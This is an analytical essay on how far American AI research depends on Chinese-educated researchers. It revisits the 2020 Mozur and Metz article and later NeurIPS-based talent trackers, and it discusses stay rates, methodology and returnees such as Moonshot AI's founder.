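# Paul Mozur and Cade Metz on Chinese-born AI talent in the United States

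## What the 2020 article reported

The New York Times published the news article "A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.: Chinese Talent" by Paul Mozur and Cade Metz on 9 June 2020. Mozur and Metz reported that researchers educated in China did much of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) work in the United States, and that the Trump administration's efforts to keep some of them out could weaken the American position. Mozur covers technology and geopolitics in Asia, and moved to Taiwan after China expelled him and several other journalists in 2020, according to Talking Biz News. Metz covers AI for the paper, which he joined from *Wired* magazine.

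Relations between the two countries were then at their worst in decades. UNAM's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* (2020), a Spanish-language summary of the article from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, recounts the background as Mozur and Metz gave it. China regarded AI as strategically important and was spending heavily to draw researchers to Chinese companies and institutions. Washington had cracked down on espionage and tightened enforcement of disclosure rules at universities. It now planned to cancel the visas of Chinese graduate students and researchers from universities with ties to China's military. (Proclamation 10043, the presidential order barring certain people in this group from entering the country, was eleven days old.)

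MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the think-tank study at the centre of the article, mentions two harsher proposals. One was to suspend Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work in the United States for one to three years after they graduate. The other was a bill to ban visas for Chinese graduate students in every scientific and technical field.

### Project Maven

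The article opens with Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon launched in 2017 to bring AI into military work, starting with software that identifies objects in drone video. The military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, give the example of five people who watched one screen all day and still missed a lot. The Pentagon relied on about a dozen Google engineers for the software, many of them Chinese citizens. According to UNAM's summary, five or six were Chinese citizens. That fits "many", but the summary contains errors (it turns one of the women in the story into a man), so the exact number is uncertain.

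It is surprising that Chinese citizens helped build Maven, a military project, and more so because its backers had conceived it partly with a war against China in mind. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the programme in 2026, told The Wire China that Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary behind it, was worried about China. Work had seen that the Chinese military had spent ten years studying the weak points of American forces, and he wanted to use AI to stay ahead.

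Mozur and Metz gave two reasons why the Pentagon accepted this: the work involved no classified data, and the department needed the most qualified people it could find. Other sources partly support both. When the contract became public in March 2018, a Google spokesperson told Vanian (2018), in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*, that the military would use the technology only "on unclassified data". Manson described the recruiting in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven day to day, saw Google as the "global A team". He wanted DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, but couldn't get a response. He then tried Google Brain, its research group in California, also without success. The engineers he got came from his third choice, Google Cloud, the division that sells computing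 to other organisations and was looking for customers.

The size of the team is also somewhat uncertain. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes an internal timeline in which Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, met 50 members of the team in October 2017. The dozen engineers may have been the technical core of a larger group. But five or six Chinese citizens out of 50 would be much less striking than five or six out of twelve, and the timeline, as The Intercept describes it, doesn't give anyone's nationality.

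Fei-Fei Li, then the head scientist at Google Cloud and by 2020 a professor at Stanford, helped oversee the team. In the leaked emails, from September 2017, she warned colleagues that the contract was "red meat to the media" and urged them to protect the company's image as a maker of "Humanistic AI". The sales staff were keen because, according to the same emails, Google's share was $15 million over 18 months and the programme's budget was expected to grow to $250 million a year. Google was working through another contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that barred either company from issuing a press release without the other's consent.

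The secrecy lasted until March 2018. Thousands of Google employees then signed a petition against the work, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the company said it would let the contract expire in March 2019, as The Intercept later recounted. Days later it published a set of AI principles and announced that it would not support the use of AI in weapons or seek follow-on Maven contracts. The signatories objected to "warfare technology", not to who was building it or their nationality, so the end of the contract is not evidence that the staffing had gone wrong.

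Maven continued, and Cukor turned to the data company Palantir for the digital map he had hoped Google would make. Every American combatant command now uses that map. Google withdrew its pledge on weapons in February 2025. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in spring 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon run its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The "no classified data" reasoning would be harder to apply to such a contract, although the engineers who build a model need not see the data the military gives it.

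The article's most original reporting is about the staffing of Maven, an unclassified project on which American defence officials weighed the risk of employing Chinese citizens against the disadvantages of doing without them, and chose to employ them. The article does not show whether officials made the same choice elsewhere, or would have made it on a more sensitive project.

### The studies behind the argument

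Mozur and Metz relied on other people's research for the claim that Chinese researchers mattered to American AI in general. Their main source was the Global AI Talent Tracker, which Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee of MacroPolo released on the day the article appeared. Sheehan and Banerjee took researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, and looked up where each had studied and was now working.

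NeurIPS is one of the main conferences where AI researchers present new work, much of it on neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent progress in the field. In 2019 it accepted only 21.6% of submitted papers, or 1,428, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo treats an accepted author as a "top-tier" researcher, meaning someone in roughly the top 20% of the field.

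That label should be read with care, because an acceptance rate is a share of the papers submitted to this conference, not of people. The count leaves out engineers who build systems but don't publish, however good they are. Some of the Maven team may have been such engineers, so the article's opening story and its main statistic could well concern different kinds of workers. In an earlier version of the research, MacroPolo (2019) acknowledged that a fuller picture would need citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests.

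Mozur and Metz cited the tracker's finding that nearly a third of the authors had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and that most of these authors now lived in the United States. They also cited a finding from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later.

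Mozur and Metz also told readers who produced the tracker. MacroPolo was the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute, which Henry Paulson, a former Treasury Secretary, founded in 2011. The Paulson Institute (2020) described its purpose as fostering a relationship between the United States and China that helps to maintain global order. An organisation with that mission would presumably welcome a finding that openness to Chinese researchers is beneficial, so the disclosure was worth making. It gives readers more reason to be careful about MacroPolo's policy conclusions than about its head count, which they can check against the same conference papers and CVs.

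### Chinese-born, Chinese citizen, Chinese-educated

"Chinese talent" can mean several things, and the article's evidence uses more than one of them.

Citizenship, the legal category, determines who needs a visa and, for the most part, who can hold a security clearance. The Maven story is about citizenship. Birthplace is broader because it includes people born in China who have since become citizens of another country. Metz and Tan (2025) used birthplace in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, where they reported that seven of the 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named as recruits to Meta's new Superintelligence Lab were born in China.

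In its tracker, MacroPolo defines a researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their undergraduate degree, and "Chinese-origin researcher" generally has the same meaning in talent studies. This definition is practical because researchers list their universities on their CVs but not their citizenship. Even so, the work can be laborious. For the 2019 version of the research, MacroPolo began with 1,087 conference authors who had Chinese surnames, drew a random sample of 69, and investigated where each one came from, went to graduate school and worked.

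The proxy can miss Chinese-born researchers or wrongly count others as Chinese. Fei-Fei Li was born in Beijing, moved to New Jersey as a teenager and earned her undergraduate degree at Princeton, so MacroPolo's rule counts her as American. It also counts a Chinese citizen who arrives at 18 to attend an American college as American, and a South Korean who studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing as Chinese. Among researchers in the United States, missing those born in China is probably the more common error, so the tracker probably understates their number somewhat.

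The more serious problem for the article's argument about visas, though, is that the tracker overcounts the people visa rules could affect. It counts somebody who graduated from Tsinghua in 1995, moved to California and became an American citizen as a Chinese-origin researcher, even though visa rules no longer apply to them. The tracker's figures therefore show how much American AI has relied on past immigration from China, but they are a much rougher guide to how many people a given restriction would affect.

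### The people quoted, and the prediction

Mozur and Metz used four named people to connect these numbers to a warning that broad efforts to block Chinese talent could undermine the American lead in AI. The warning came from Sheehan, who was blunter in a Paulson Institute press release the same day. He said there that the advantage "will disappear if the US begins closing its doors" to foreign researchers, including those from China.

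Jack Clark, then policy director at the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI and co-chair of the AI Index, a yearly effort to track progress in the field, told the reporters that people, not algorithms, are the key ingredient in much AI research. The article's warning matters because of this premise. Clark's reasoning was presumably that researchers publish their algorithms for anyone to use, while the skill to come up with the next one stays with the researcher. If so, a country that turns away researchers loses skill that it cannot get from their published work. The nationality of conference authors would matter much less if progress depended mostly on, say, computing power.

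Lisa Li and Robert Yan spoke from experience. Li, a Chinese engineer who had studied at Johns Hopkins University, helped organise a petition in support of foreign students' access to the United States. She said that ending international exchange would destroy American competitiveness. She had an obvious stake in the question, and one engineer is not well placed to judge a country's competitiveness, but she could speak with more authority about her own choice. She said she preferred to live and work in America partly because sexism was rife in the Chinese technology industry, a reason that had little to do with geopolitics.

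Yan had left Google and returned to China, but he estimated that only one in ten of his Chinese colleagues in the United States had done the same. That is close to what CSET found for people with doctorates. He also thought that many Chinese companies were not yet the best place to do high-level theoretical research.

Mozur and Metz concluded that for many Chinese students the decision to stay or leave had been more personal than political. This fits a little poorly with the article's warning, which covers both visa measures and worsening relations in general. If people choose a country for its research jobs or workplace culture, a diplomatic quarrel might not change many of their decisions, but a visa refusal takes the choice away. The case for worry is therefore stronger for the visa measures.

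In MacroPolo's most drastic scenario, every researcher of Chinese origin would lose the right to study or work in America, and the country would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers. This is more a calculation than a forecast, because it assumes that everyone affected would return to the country of their first degree rather than move to Canada or Britain, and no government had proposed anything so sweeping.

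The article's warning, as UNAM summarizes it, gave no date and no estimate of size. The evidence available in June 2020 could not have supplied such an estimate. In a passage that CSET reproduces, Mozur and Metz acknowledge that the stay-rate figures ran only through 2018 and showed no sign of decline. Against that, they could cite only "some organizations" that believed more recent tensions had already begun to affect where researchers went.

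## Where leading AI researchers studied and where they work

MacroPolo repeated its count of authors for NeurIPS 2022 and closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then took over the Global AI Talent Tracker. They published their edition, which covers NeurIPS 2025, in September 2026 as *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* Over the three editions, China overtook the United States as the country where the largest number of these researchers work. But Chinese-educated researchers make up a larger share of those working in the United States than they did when Mozur and Metz wrote.

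### How the tracker works

For 2019, MacroPolo's team picked 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random, which gave them 675 authors (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). They searched LinkedIn and personal and academic websites for each author's undergraduate university, graduate school and workplace.

A researcher's workplace can be hard to classify. MacroPolo included current graduate students, so a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford counts towards the American total just as a Google engineer does. Multinational companies are also difficult to classify, as Kaiming He's career shows. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site Phoenix of a Washington Post article by Ma, reports that He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There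 he and his colleagues wrote a paper on "residual" neural networks that is, by *Nature*'s count, the most cited of this century. His job there was at an American institution if classified by company headquarters, but in China if classified by physical location. MacroPolo used headquarters to describe researchers at American institutions in 2019, but physical location to show where Chinese graduates had ended up.

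For 2025, Ma and Yang switched to collecting data from OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). They used AI coding tools to help process the entries, and people checked the results. This let them cover the 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors whose histories were complete.

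### Three editions

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors in the sample | 675 | about 3,150 | 10,280 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% or 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the US | 20% | 18% or 20% | 13% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% or 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% or 27% | 41% |
| Retention rate for China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

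Where the 2022 column has two figures, the first comes from MacroPolo's original edition or accounts of it, and the second from Carnegie China's 2026 edition. The 2022 sample size of about 3,150 is inferred from the number and share of researchers with Chinese first degrees. 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report with detailed figures from the new edition, gives these as 1,460 and 46.3%.

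The New York Times covered the 2022 edition in March 2024. Its article, *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*, reported that China had produced almost half of the world's top AI researchers, up from about a third three years earlier, while about 18% came from American undergraduate institutions. The "key metric" was where researchers had studied. The United States still had a comfortable lead in where they worked, which matters more to the argument Mozur and Metz made in 2020. But the newspaper also reported that growing numbers of Chinese researchers were staying in China, after a decade in which many of the best had left for American doctorates and mostly remained in the United States. Three years after that conference, the United States had also lost its lead in where researchers worked.

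Sources differ on the size of the American lead over China in 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang put it at 42% to 28%, while the 2026 edition puts it at 46% to 27%. The methodology note to Sheehan and Zhuang's article covers only the 2019 sample, so it doesn't explain the difference. Part of the difference could come from whether researchers are counted by their employer's headquarters or by their physical location, which determines whether Microsoft's Beijing staff count toward the American or the Chinese share. But that choice can't affect where researchers went to university, and the figures for first degrees differ too. A likelier cause is that Ma and Yang recalculated the 2022 shares using only researchers with complete career histories, as they did for 2025. If so, 46% is the better figure to compare with the 34% for 2025, and the American share fell by 12 points in three years rather than eight.

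The baseline also affects a finding that bears directly on the 2020 article. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the share of researchers in the United States whose first degrees were from China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The detailed figures imply a rise from about 32% to 36%. But KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that the original 2022 edition put the share at 38%. Measured against that figure, the share fell slightly, so it is hard to say whether it has risen or fallen since 2022.

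The share of researchers in the United States who studied in China has risen since 2019, though. That year, 27% of the researchers at American institutions had a Chinese first degree and 31% had an American one. In the 2025 sample, by the same arithmetic, about 1,250 (36%) of the 3,514 researchers working in the United States had studied in China and about 1,210 (34%) had studied in America. So the claim that Chinese-educated researchers do much of the leading AI work in the United States is truer now than when Mozur and Metz made it, at least for research that gets published.

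### A smaller share of a much larger conference

A fall from 59% to 34% sounds like an exodus from American laboratories, but NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. A rough way to allow for this is to multiply each country's share of authors by the number of accepted papers:

- **United States:** 59% × 1,428 ≈ 840 in 2019; 46% × 2,671 ≈ 1,230 in 2022; 34% × 5,823 ≈ 1,980 in 2025.
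- **China:** 11% × 1,428 ≈ 160 in 2019; 27% × 2,671 ≈ 720 in 2022; 41% × 5,823 ≈ 2,390 in 2025.

The United States' total more than doubled, while the country's share fell by 25 points. China's total rose about fifteenfold. Using 42% as the American share in 2022 gives a total of about 1,120 instead of 1,230, but the overall trend is the same.

This arithmetic is rough because it counts papers rather than people, and papers now have more authors. The 175 papers in the 2019 sample had about four authors each, and 600 papers from 2025 that The Economist examined had more than six. The number of people has therefore probably grown faster than the number of papers.

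These people may not all be as exceptional as the 2019 group. The acceptance rate has not fallen since 2019. MacroPolo gives 25.6% for 2022, and it was about a quarter in 2025. But far more people now apply, so a similar rate doesn't guarantee the same standard. The Carnegie Endowment's description of NeurIPS authors as the "Navy Seals" of the field is odd for a group of 25,677 people.

A second calculation, closer to the 2020 article's subject, gives Chinese-origin researchers in the United States as a share of the whole sample. In 2019 about 29% of authors had Chinese first degrees and 56% of those were in the United States, so the share was about 16% (29% × 56%). Sheehan and Zhuang's direct count is slightly lower, at 100 of 675, or 15%. The 2026 edition's figures give about 15% for 2022 (46% × 32%) and about 12% for 2025 (57% × 21%).

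The group on which Mozur and Metz said America depended has therefore shrunk as a share of the world's NeurIPS authors. Its number, scaled by papers in the same rough way, grew from about 230 to about 710. This growth suggests that Chinese talent has not simply abandoned the United States, though China has added these researchers much faster.

### Who stays in China

The most striking change is in the share of Chinese-origin authors working in China, which rose from about a third in 2019 to more than two-thirds in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment suggests two likely reasons: China's AI industry has more jobs to offer, and tighter visa rules have made it harder to come to the United States, particularly for graduate students in science and engineering. Both are plausible, but the tracker doesn't measure the effect of either. About two-thirds of the rise had happened by 2022, during a period when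 the pandemic had also closed both countries' borders.

The change in where Chinese-origin researchers work accounts for most of the fall in the American share of the sample. If 56% of them had still worked in the United States and 34% in China in 2025, as in 2019, the United States would have had about 54% of the whole sample and China about 21%. Ma and Yang found 34% and 41%.

Some of the missing researchers might never have moved to America. The tracker samples people who had a paper accepted that year and traces their careers backwards, rather than following a class of graduates forward. If universities in Hangzhou and Hefei improve, and students who would always have stayed there begin to get papers into NeurIPS, the retention rate rises even though nobody has changed their plans. It also rises if a student who would have gone to Stanford stays at Tsinghua. The difference matters a great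 deal for American policy because only the second kind of student is someone the United States could have recruited by staying open to people from abroad.

The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model whose performance surprised American companies in January 2025, held a degree from outside China. This suggests that China can now train people to the highest level at home, though it doesn't show how many of them had wanted to leave. The Economist also found that more people were coming back. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12% had returned to China by the 2019 conference and 28% by the 2025 one. Other countries had been able to recruit these people before they returned.

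Even so, far more researchers have left China than have moved there. In the 2025 sample, 1,847 people with Chinese first degrees worked elsewhere, while 118 with foreign first degrees worked in China, according to 헤럴드경제. The United States had 2,300 researchers from abroad, more than half of them from China, and 155 of its own had left.

The Carnegie Endowment reports 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes that one researcher in China as having made "the opposite journey". The figures include everyone now living in the other country, however long ago they moved, so they do not measure how many people moved in 2025.

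The fall from 46 to 30 deserves little weight. The sample had about 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States in 2025, so the ratio implies about 42 US-origin researchers in China. The same calculation gives about ten for 2022, and two or three more in that year's sample would have brought the ratio well below 40. Because the tracker defines origin by first degree, some of the 42 are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and then returned home.

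### How far to trust the counts

In a simple random sample of 675 people, chance could move a figure like 29% or 59% by 3 to 4 points in either direction. But MacroPolo's team sampled papers, and co-authors often work in the same department and sometimes went to the same university, so the margin is larger. If everyone on each paper had the same background, the sample would amount to only 175 independent observations and the margin would be about 7 points. The real margin is somewhere in between. A rise from 29% to 57% is far too large to be due to chance, but a difference of two or three points between 2019 and a later year could be.

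The 2025 edition covers 10,280 authors, so random error is a minor problem. Selection bias is a bigger one, because Ma and Yang could include only authors who had filled in their profiles. If doctoral students at Chinese universities fill in their profiles more carefully than senior engineers at American companies, the count overstates China's share. The AI tools could also have introduced errors that the human checks missed.

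The Economist ran a separate count in 2026 that is much less exposed to this problem. Its journalists applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. They found that 51% had begun their studies in China and 12% in the United States, while about 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. All four figures are lower than Carnegie China's by roughly a tenth or less, as one would expect if The Economist kept authors with missing records in its totals while Ma and Yang left them out.

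The two counts are nearly the same on the main comparisons. The Economist put China's retention rate at 68%, against Carnegie China's 69%. It found that roughly 35% of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, about as many as had one from the United States. This also matches the 2026 edition. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that more NeurIPS authors now work in China than in the United States. That year was also the first in which more of the conference's papers had lead authors in China than in America or Europe.

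Researchers don't all have the same reasons to publish, which weakens both counts, and a better sample of NeurIPS papers wouldn't fix that. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's open release of models may also encourage publication. Leading American researchers increasingly work in companies that keep their methods secret. The rankings of institutions fit this explanation. In 2022 Google had more NeurIPS authors than any other institution, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Google had dropped to seventh, Microsoft and Meta had left the top ten, and Peking University and Tsinghua led the list. The companies were probably publishing less, or the universities' output had grown faster, since three of the richest companies in the world seem unlikely to have run short of good researchers. In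 either case, the American share of authors would fall by more than the American share of talent.

Information about who works inside these companies is incomplete. The Economist looked up 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is much lower than 35%, but the list included marketing, design and management staff. According to a leaked list of the researchers at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, half came from China. Neither list is representative of American AI companies in general, and the true figure for their research staff could be anywhere between those two figures.

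The results also depend on how selective the count is. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), an early version of the tracker based on the 2018 conference, found that about a quarter of all authors were Chinese-born. But among the 113 authors whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, a much more selective group, only ten were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join them. MacroPolo found that the United States was still far ahead in 2022 as a workplace for roughly the top 2% of researchers.

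A broader count of researchers puts China ahead. The data company Digital Science, whose figures 凤凰网 cites, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Nearly half of China's are students, against about 30% in the West, according to The Economist, so many of them are still unproven. The Economist calculates that if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028. That forecast may well hold for NeurIPS authors, but it is much less reliable for the few hundred people who build the most advanced models, many of whom no longer publish.

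## Whether Chinese researchers in the United States stay

Several groups have followed individual careers and found that most Chinese-origin AI researchers who settle in the United States remain there, although the evidence is much better for people who arrived before 2019 than for those who came later. Conference counts can't answer this question because they don't show whether a researcher in Beijing moved there from California or never left Beijing.

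### The stay rates behind the 2020 article

Mozur and Metz's "nine in ten" came from *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, which Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET published in December 2019. They collected the career histories of 2,000 people who had recently completed AI doctorates at American universities. About 90% of the international graduates took a job in the United States after graduating, and more than 80% were still there five years later. CSET put the five-year figure for Chinese graduates at 91%. Among graduates of all nationalities who left, fewer than one in five went to China.

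Zwetsloot also looked for a decline, and reported in Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?* that around 90% of 2018's international graduates stayed to work right after graduating, about the same as in 2014. But a five-year stay rate published in 2019 can only cover people who graduated in about 2014 or earlier, and they made most of their decisions before relations deteriorated. For the class of 2018, CSET had data on little more than first jobs. The study also covered only PhD graduates, who make up 5% of international AI graduates. Master's students make up 79%, and Zwetsloot knew of no good data on how many of them stay.

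MacroPolo reached a similar figure with a different method. Of the Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors in its 2019 sample who had completed graduate study in the United States, 88% had stayed to work and 10% had returned to China. The group includes both recent graduates and veterans, so the 88% doesn't measure how many stay after a fixed number of years. The sample also leaves out anyone who returned to China and stopped publishing.

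In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used later publications to trace people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities. About 10% had left the United States within five years and 25% within 15. For AI, the 15-year figure was between 20% and 30%. These percentages include American graduates, who seldom leave. The overall 15-year rate is about half the foreign share of each graduating class, so if nearly all those who leave are foreign, close to half of the foreign graduates leave within 15 years.

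That sounds much worse than CSET's figures, but Shvadron and colleagues could follow only people who kept publishing. According to CSET, around 60% of international AI PhD graduates join companies, where many stop publishing and so drop out of this kind of data. Chinese graduates have also been more likely to stay than most. Even so, the 91% stay rate covers only five years and may not hold over a lifetime.

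### A hundred researchers, six years later

The best evidence on what happened after 2019 is the follow-up that Sheehan and Zhuang published in December 2025. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, they found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities and three in other countries.

Of the 87 researchers, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of the company employees are at seven of the largest American technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three of the 87 have founded American startups. Of the ten who went to China, five are professors at leading universities, two founded companies and two hold senior positions at large technology firms.

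With a sample of 100, the margin of error is fairly wide. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 92% for the share still at American institutions and about 6% to 17% for the share at Chinese ones. The 87 counted as having stayed could also include someone working at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, because MacroPolo classified institutions by where they are headquartered.

Thirteen departures in six years is a little over 2% a year. CSET's 91% stay rate over five years works out at just under 2% leaving each year. The comparison is loose, because new graduates and established professors don't move at the same rate, but it gives no sign of an exodus. Those six years included the pandemic, new visa restrictions and a series of espionage investigations. Sheehan told the news magazine Nikkei Asia, in an article that KrASIA republished, that the result was "honestly quite surprising".

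Most of the 100 researchers, who had all arrived by 2019, stayed, but the American share of the field still fell from 59% to 34% as the field grew. In 2019 they made up 15% of MacroPolo's sample. By 2025 NeurIPS was accepting four times as many papers, so the same group would have made up less than 4% of authors even if all of them had stayed and kept publishing. Losing 13% of them lowers the American share by about half a percentage point. Nearly all of the 25-point fall must therefore come from where newer researchers work, including Chinese graduates who never moved to America.

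High retention makes those missing arrivals a greater loss to the United States, because a student who chooses Tsinghua over Stanford would probably have stayed for years. Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019) quotes a version of this argument from Zwetsloot's team, who warned that even a brief rise in other countries' attractiveness could have "potentially irreversible consequences".

The follow-up also leaves out people who came to the United States after 2019, and there are signs that recent graduates are more likely to return to China. The Economist reported in *America is foolishly waving goodbye to thousands of Chinese boffins* that the share of foreign AI researchers who went to China after an American doctorate rose from 4% in 2019 to 8% in 2022. Few people from other countries make that move, so the rate among Chinese graduates must be higher. Its later finding that 28%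 of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025 is consistent with this, although that group includes people who studied in Britain or Singapore. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 30% of the AI researchers around them were going back, which is only one person's impression but does concern the generation the follow-up misses.

### Recruits and returnees

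In November 2025, Metz and Eli Tan used Sheehan and Zhuang's result to argue that Chinese talent still drove American AI research, much as Metz and Mozur had argued five years earlier. Their most vivid example was Meta's Superintelligence Lab. All 11 recruits whom Zuckerberg named in June 2025 were immigrants who had been educated in other countries, and seven of them were born in China. Employees joked to new hires in Meta's AI division that they should know both Mandarin and Hack, the company's own programming language.

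Eleven star recruits at one company are a poor guide to the industry, but they show whom an employer with an enormous budget most wanted to hire. Metz and Tan also cited an analysis by alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI papers. It found that American and Chinese researchers had collaborated more often since 2018 than those of any other two countries. Microsoft had co-authored at least 92 important papers with Chinese organisations.

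The article also described Yao Shunyu's move from Anthropic to Google, which he made partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. He said this accounted for about 40% of his reason for leaving, according to The Economist. A different researcher, formerly at OpenAI, whose name is spelled the same way in English, moved to China and became chief AI scientist at Tencent.

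Chinese companies are recruiting openly. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance told Nikkei Asia that it was possible to work at the frontier of AI in China too. According to Sheehan, there had been very few such jobs there five or ten years earlier.

Money is part of the appeal of returning to China. According to AI Directory's *China draws AI researchers back from Silicon Valley*, recruiters told the Financial Times that pay there could be higher after taxes and living costs. Some returnees also mentioned safety and their children's schooling, and others had come to see American work visas and green cards as less certain. 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article, adds that Shenzhen offers eligible founders up to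 1 million yuan (about $150,000). It also quotes a researcher who had studied at MIT and joined the Chinese AI company Zhipu as saying he came back for his wife, which fits what Mozur and Metz found about personal motives in 2020.

These reports are more useful for the reasons they give than for their numbers. Bloomberg's largest figures come from China's education ministry, which counted 570,600 students going abroad in 2025 and 535,600 returning. Zwetsloot had objected to the same series years earlier, when eight students returned for every ten who left. The series covers every subject, level and destination, so a student back from a one-year marketing course in Manchester counts as much as an AI researcher back from Stanford. A high overall return rate is therefore compatible with nine in ten Chinese AI PhD graduates staying in the United States.

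### Yang Zhilin and the importance of a few departures

An average gives every researcher equal weight, which is a serious weakness if a handful of them go on to build the leading companies. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, is the obvious test case. He founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models.

Yang studied at Tsinghua and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he co-wrote Transformer-XL, an influential paper on language models. He finished in 2019, after four years instead of the usual six or so. In *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Zijing Wu writes that Apple wanted to hire him, that he had interned at Google and Meta, and that he could have gone to Stanford or MIT as a postdoctoral researcher. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, said Yang thought he would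 regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't try to start a company.

By summer 2026 Moonshot was worth $35 billion and had filed to list its shares in Hong Kong. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) anyone can download. He put it about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind them.

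So one departure out of 100 produced a company that leads the United States in an important part of the field. I don't see how the 87% figure could capture that. But Moonshot has only about 300 employees, and China would still have had strong models from Alibaba and DeepSeek if Yang had taken the job at Apple. American startups also build products on Kimi, so the United States didn't lose all the benefit of his work. I can only guess at the size of the effect, but his return plausibly advanced Chinese AI by months rather than years.

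It is also unclear whether better American policy would have kept Yang. 凤凰网's *美国培养、中国创业？* (2026), a Chinese version of Wu's column, reports Salakhutdinov's view that Yang had several ways to stay. An Apple executive who heard he was going home offered him a job in the company's Beijing office. The answer also depends on when he returned. Wu puts his return in 2019, before Proclamation 10043 and the pandemic, while Sheehan and Zhuang put it in 2023, when he founded Moonshot.

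American rules are, however, particularly awkward for people who want to start companies, as Yang did. Wu points out that the visa system is designed for employees rather than founders. CSET found in 2019 that no visa suited foreign graduates who wanted to start AI companies. Among people with AI doctorates who entered the private sector, more than 40% of Americans worked at small companies, compared with fewer than 20% of foreigners. The United States may therefore be worst at keeping would-be founders, whose departure can matter most. Two of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees founded companies, compared with three of the 87 who stayed, although with so few founders the difference could be due to chance.

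Scholars disagree about whether better researchers are generally more likely to leave. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* covers Chinese scientists in all fields and reports that, between 2003 and 2022, top performers in the United States became about three percentage points more likely to return than lower performers. Shvadron and colleagues found that graduates who stayed at least five years had slightly more citations than those who left. Their data cover all nationalities and go back to 1980, so they could easily miss a recent change among Chinese scientists. Shvadron and colleagues also found that American patent holders made about 70% of the world's patent citations to papers that leavers wrote before moving, and still made 50% of those to papers written afterward.

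### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Other evidence comes from the people a Chinese company, DeepSeek, managed to recruit. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point. Most of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

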